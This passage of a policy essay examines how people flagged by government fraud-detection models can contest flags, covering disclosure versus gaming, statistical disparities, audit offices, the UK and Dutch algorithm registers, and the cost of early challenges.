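A remedy at the selection stage would have to stop the review, which would help guilty claimants as much as innocent ones. At the final decision, a court can refuse to let the agency use what it found, as the Dutch tribunal did in the Eindhoven case. EU law doesn't guarantee this even for unlawful passenger data. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-817/19* records that national law governs whether courts may admit the resulting evidence, provided that claims based on EU law get equal treatment and remain effective.

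Once a person has been cleared, there is no decision to reverse, but the agency could still compensate them for the delay, delete the flag and promise not to review them again for a set period unless it receives new information. That promise would have helped the Bristol claimant whose reviews kept restarting more than an apology. The agency would miss any errors that arose during that period, but there would probably be few among people it had just checked thoroughly.

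### Secrecy and evasion

Some evidence supports the agencies' argument that people who know what triggers a check will avoid it. Spain has a tax unit that monitors companies reporting more than €6 million in revenue. The economists Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found in 2018 that an unusually large number of companies report revenue just below that figure to avoid the monitoring.

But telling people about scrutiny can also make them more honest. In a Danish experiment that Henrik Kleven and colleagues published in 2011, taxpayers who received a letter threatening an audit before they filed reported more income. Neither study tested the effect of revealing which details an agency's model uses, and there seems to be very little direct evidence on this. DWP and the Dutch government both argued that disclosure would help people evade their checks, but neither appears to have published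 an estimate of how much.

The risk of gaming depends on whether people can change the detail that triggers the flag. People can't change their age to evade a check, but a fraudster can easily declare a lower rent. Agencies also want some of the behavior they call gaming. If claimants start reporting their earnings accurately because they know a mismatch with tax records leads to a review, the agency has fewer errors to find.

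Disclosing the factors but not the thresholds would address most of the problem shown by the Spanish companies. A claimant could learn that her rent and a recent change of bank account contributed to the flag, without learning how much each counted. This works for a model with dozens of factors, but less well for a simple rule, where naming the factor may reveal nearly the whole rule. Telling people what different data would have prevented the flag has a similar weakness, because they could compare their letters and work out roughly where the threshold lies. An agency can reduce this risk by describing the change in words, such as "typical for the area", instead of giving a figure.

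An agency could also wait until the case closes to tell the person she was flagged. This protects the investigation, but she may apply again next month, while the same model is still in use, and what she learned could help her evade it. Delay therefore addresses worries about destroyed evidence better than worries about evasion.

A court or auditor can inspect the model's thresholds and weights in private, as the Court of Justice of the European Union allows where state security is at stake. But a judge then hears only the agency's account of how the model works, and may not have the statistical training to question it. An independent expert could help, but the cost makes sense for a test case and not for every late payment.

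The best arrangement would give the flagged person the factors behind the flag and give the court or auditor the full model. Complete secrecy might be justified for a short time during a criminal investigation, but it is hard to defend when a reviewer has already cleared a benefit claimant.

### What one person's case cannot show

A claimant cannot tell from even a full explanation of her flag whether the model treats her group unfairly. In the earlier example, two groups make the same number of errors, but the model flags group A three times as often as group B. A claimant in group A may get an accurate explanation that her rent was high, but her file does not show how many people in group B have high rents, how often the model flags them or how many of their errors it misses.

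Somebody with access to all the claims, unlike a lawyer who sees only flagged clients, could find the disparity quickly. A random 500 claims from each group would include about 38 flags in A and 13 in B, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. (A gap in flags does not by itself prove unfairness, so the investigator would also need the random checks that reveal missed errors.)

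Associations can challenge the system without waiting for a flagged person to come forward. The Belgian league did this in the passenger case, so no traveller had to prove a match to start it. *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* examines how the league got the question before the EU's judges. The GDPR also lets a non-profit group complain on behalf of a person who authorises it, and countries may allow complaints without that authorisation. These cases can change the rules for millions of people, but they take years and rarely compensate anyone.

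Equality bodies can supply statistics that a single claimant lacks. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed data from the childcare benefits scandal and found that the tax authority had selected parents of foreign origin for scrutiny more often than other parents. A parent who brought her own case to the institute could rely on this analysis, and the tax authority then had to show that it had not discriminated against her.

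Audit offices can examine systems that the people affected may never hear about, and find faults that those people could hardly discover themselves. The Dutch audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, investigated iTrechter, a profiling tool that the police use. Its *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to parliament, reports that the police had justified the characteristics in the profiles with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, but had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. In about half the profiles that the auditors examined, the police had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data. They had also never carried out the required assessment of the tool's privacy risks.

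The auditors cannot award her anything, though, and they choose which tools to examine. Regulators can intervene more forcefully. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties notes that Dutch regulators have done so several times in recent years after signs of discrimination or other breaches of rights. But a regulator that relies on complaints will hear little about flags until agencies start telling people they have been flagged.

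### Public registers

A person can learn from a public register that a model exists and whom to ask about it, but not whether the model flagged her. Britain made its register mandatory for central government in 2024. The register held 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI* put the number at 125 in the spring of 2026. By August, Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counted 136 records from 73 public bodies.

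Nobody outside government can tell what share of the tools this represents. The government met its target of publishing every tool in scope by the end of 2025, but the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March of that year, and it left out the public bodies attached to those departments. Councils, which administer Housing Benefit for many people, do not have to publish at all. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets organisations withhold details that might prejudice law enforcement or allow "gaming". DWP, which is among the bodies with the most records, withholds such details in its entry for the advances model.

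The Dutch register is also unfinished. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that agencies had an incentive not to classify their AI as high-risk, because they could then avoid the strictest legal requirements. The economics ministry planned to have all its high-risk AI in the register by the end of 2025, but expected each of its organisations to register only one other important algorithm by then, if it had any. It aimed to add the rest, including risk-selection tools, by March 2026. In June 2026 the interior ministry still listed filling the register as work in progress, and it acknowledged that agencies may not recognise some of their tools as risk selection. An agency may therefore have such a tool even if the register does not list one.

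### Whether people should be able to contest every flag

The main argument against a right to contest flags is that it would halt enforcement. Suppose one in five of the 5,000 flagged claimants objected before the review, and each objection took two hours. The agency would spend 2,000 of its 3,750 hours on objections and could review only about 2,300 claims a month. Claimants with something to hide would have the strongest reason to object, because their payments would continue during the delay.

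The usual alternative is to hear challenges to the flag only together with the final decision. Careful reviewers find fault with 1,700 of the flagged claims. If a tenth of those claimants appealed and also contested the flag, the agency would need 340 hours, or 9% of its reviewers' time, and it would have to handle many of those appeals anyway. (The rates and times are invented, but early challenges would cost more under most plausible assumptions, since they involve more people.)

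This is the better rule for most cases, but it has two gaps. First, a challenge at the end does little unless the court is willing to examine how the agency chose the claim, as well as whether the refusal was correct. Second, the rule excludes the 3,150 people with correct claims whom reviewers clear. They need a simple written complaint process that does not delay anything. If 2% of them used it and each complaint took half an hour, the agency would spend about 32 hours a month on them. An auditor could then check the complaints for patterns that no single complainant could see.

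A flag that stops a payment by itself needs a faster challenge procedure. A claimant who has lost her income cannot wait until the final decision to object, so the agency should either keep paying her until a person has reviewed the claim or hear her objection within days.
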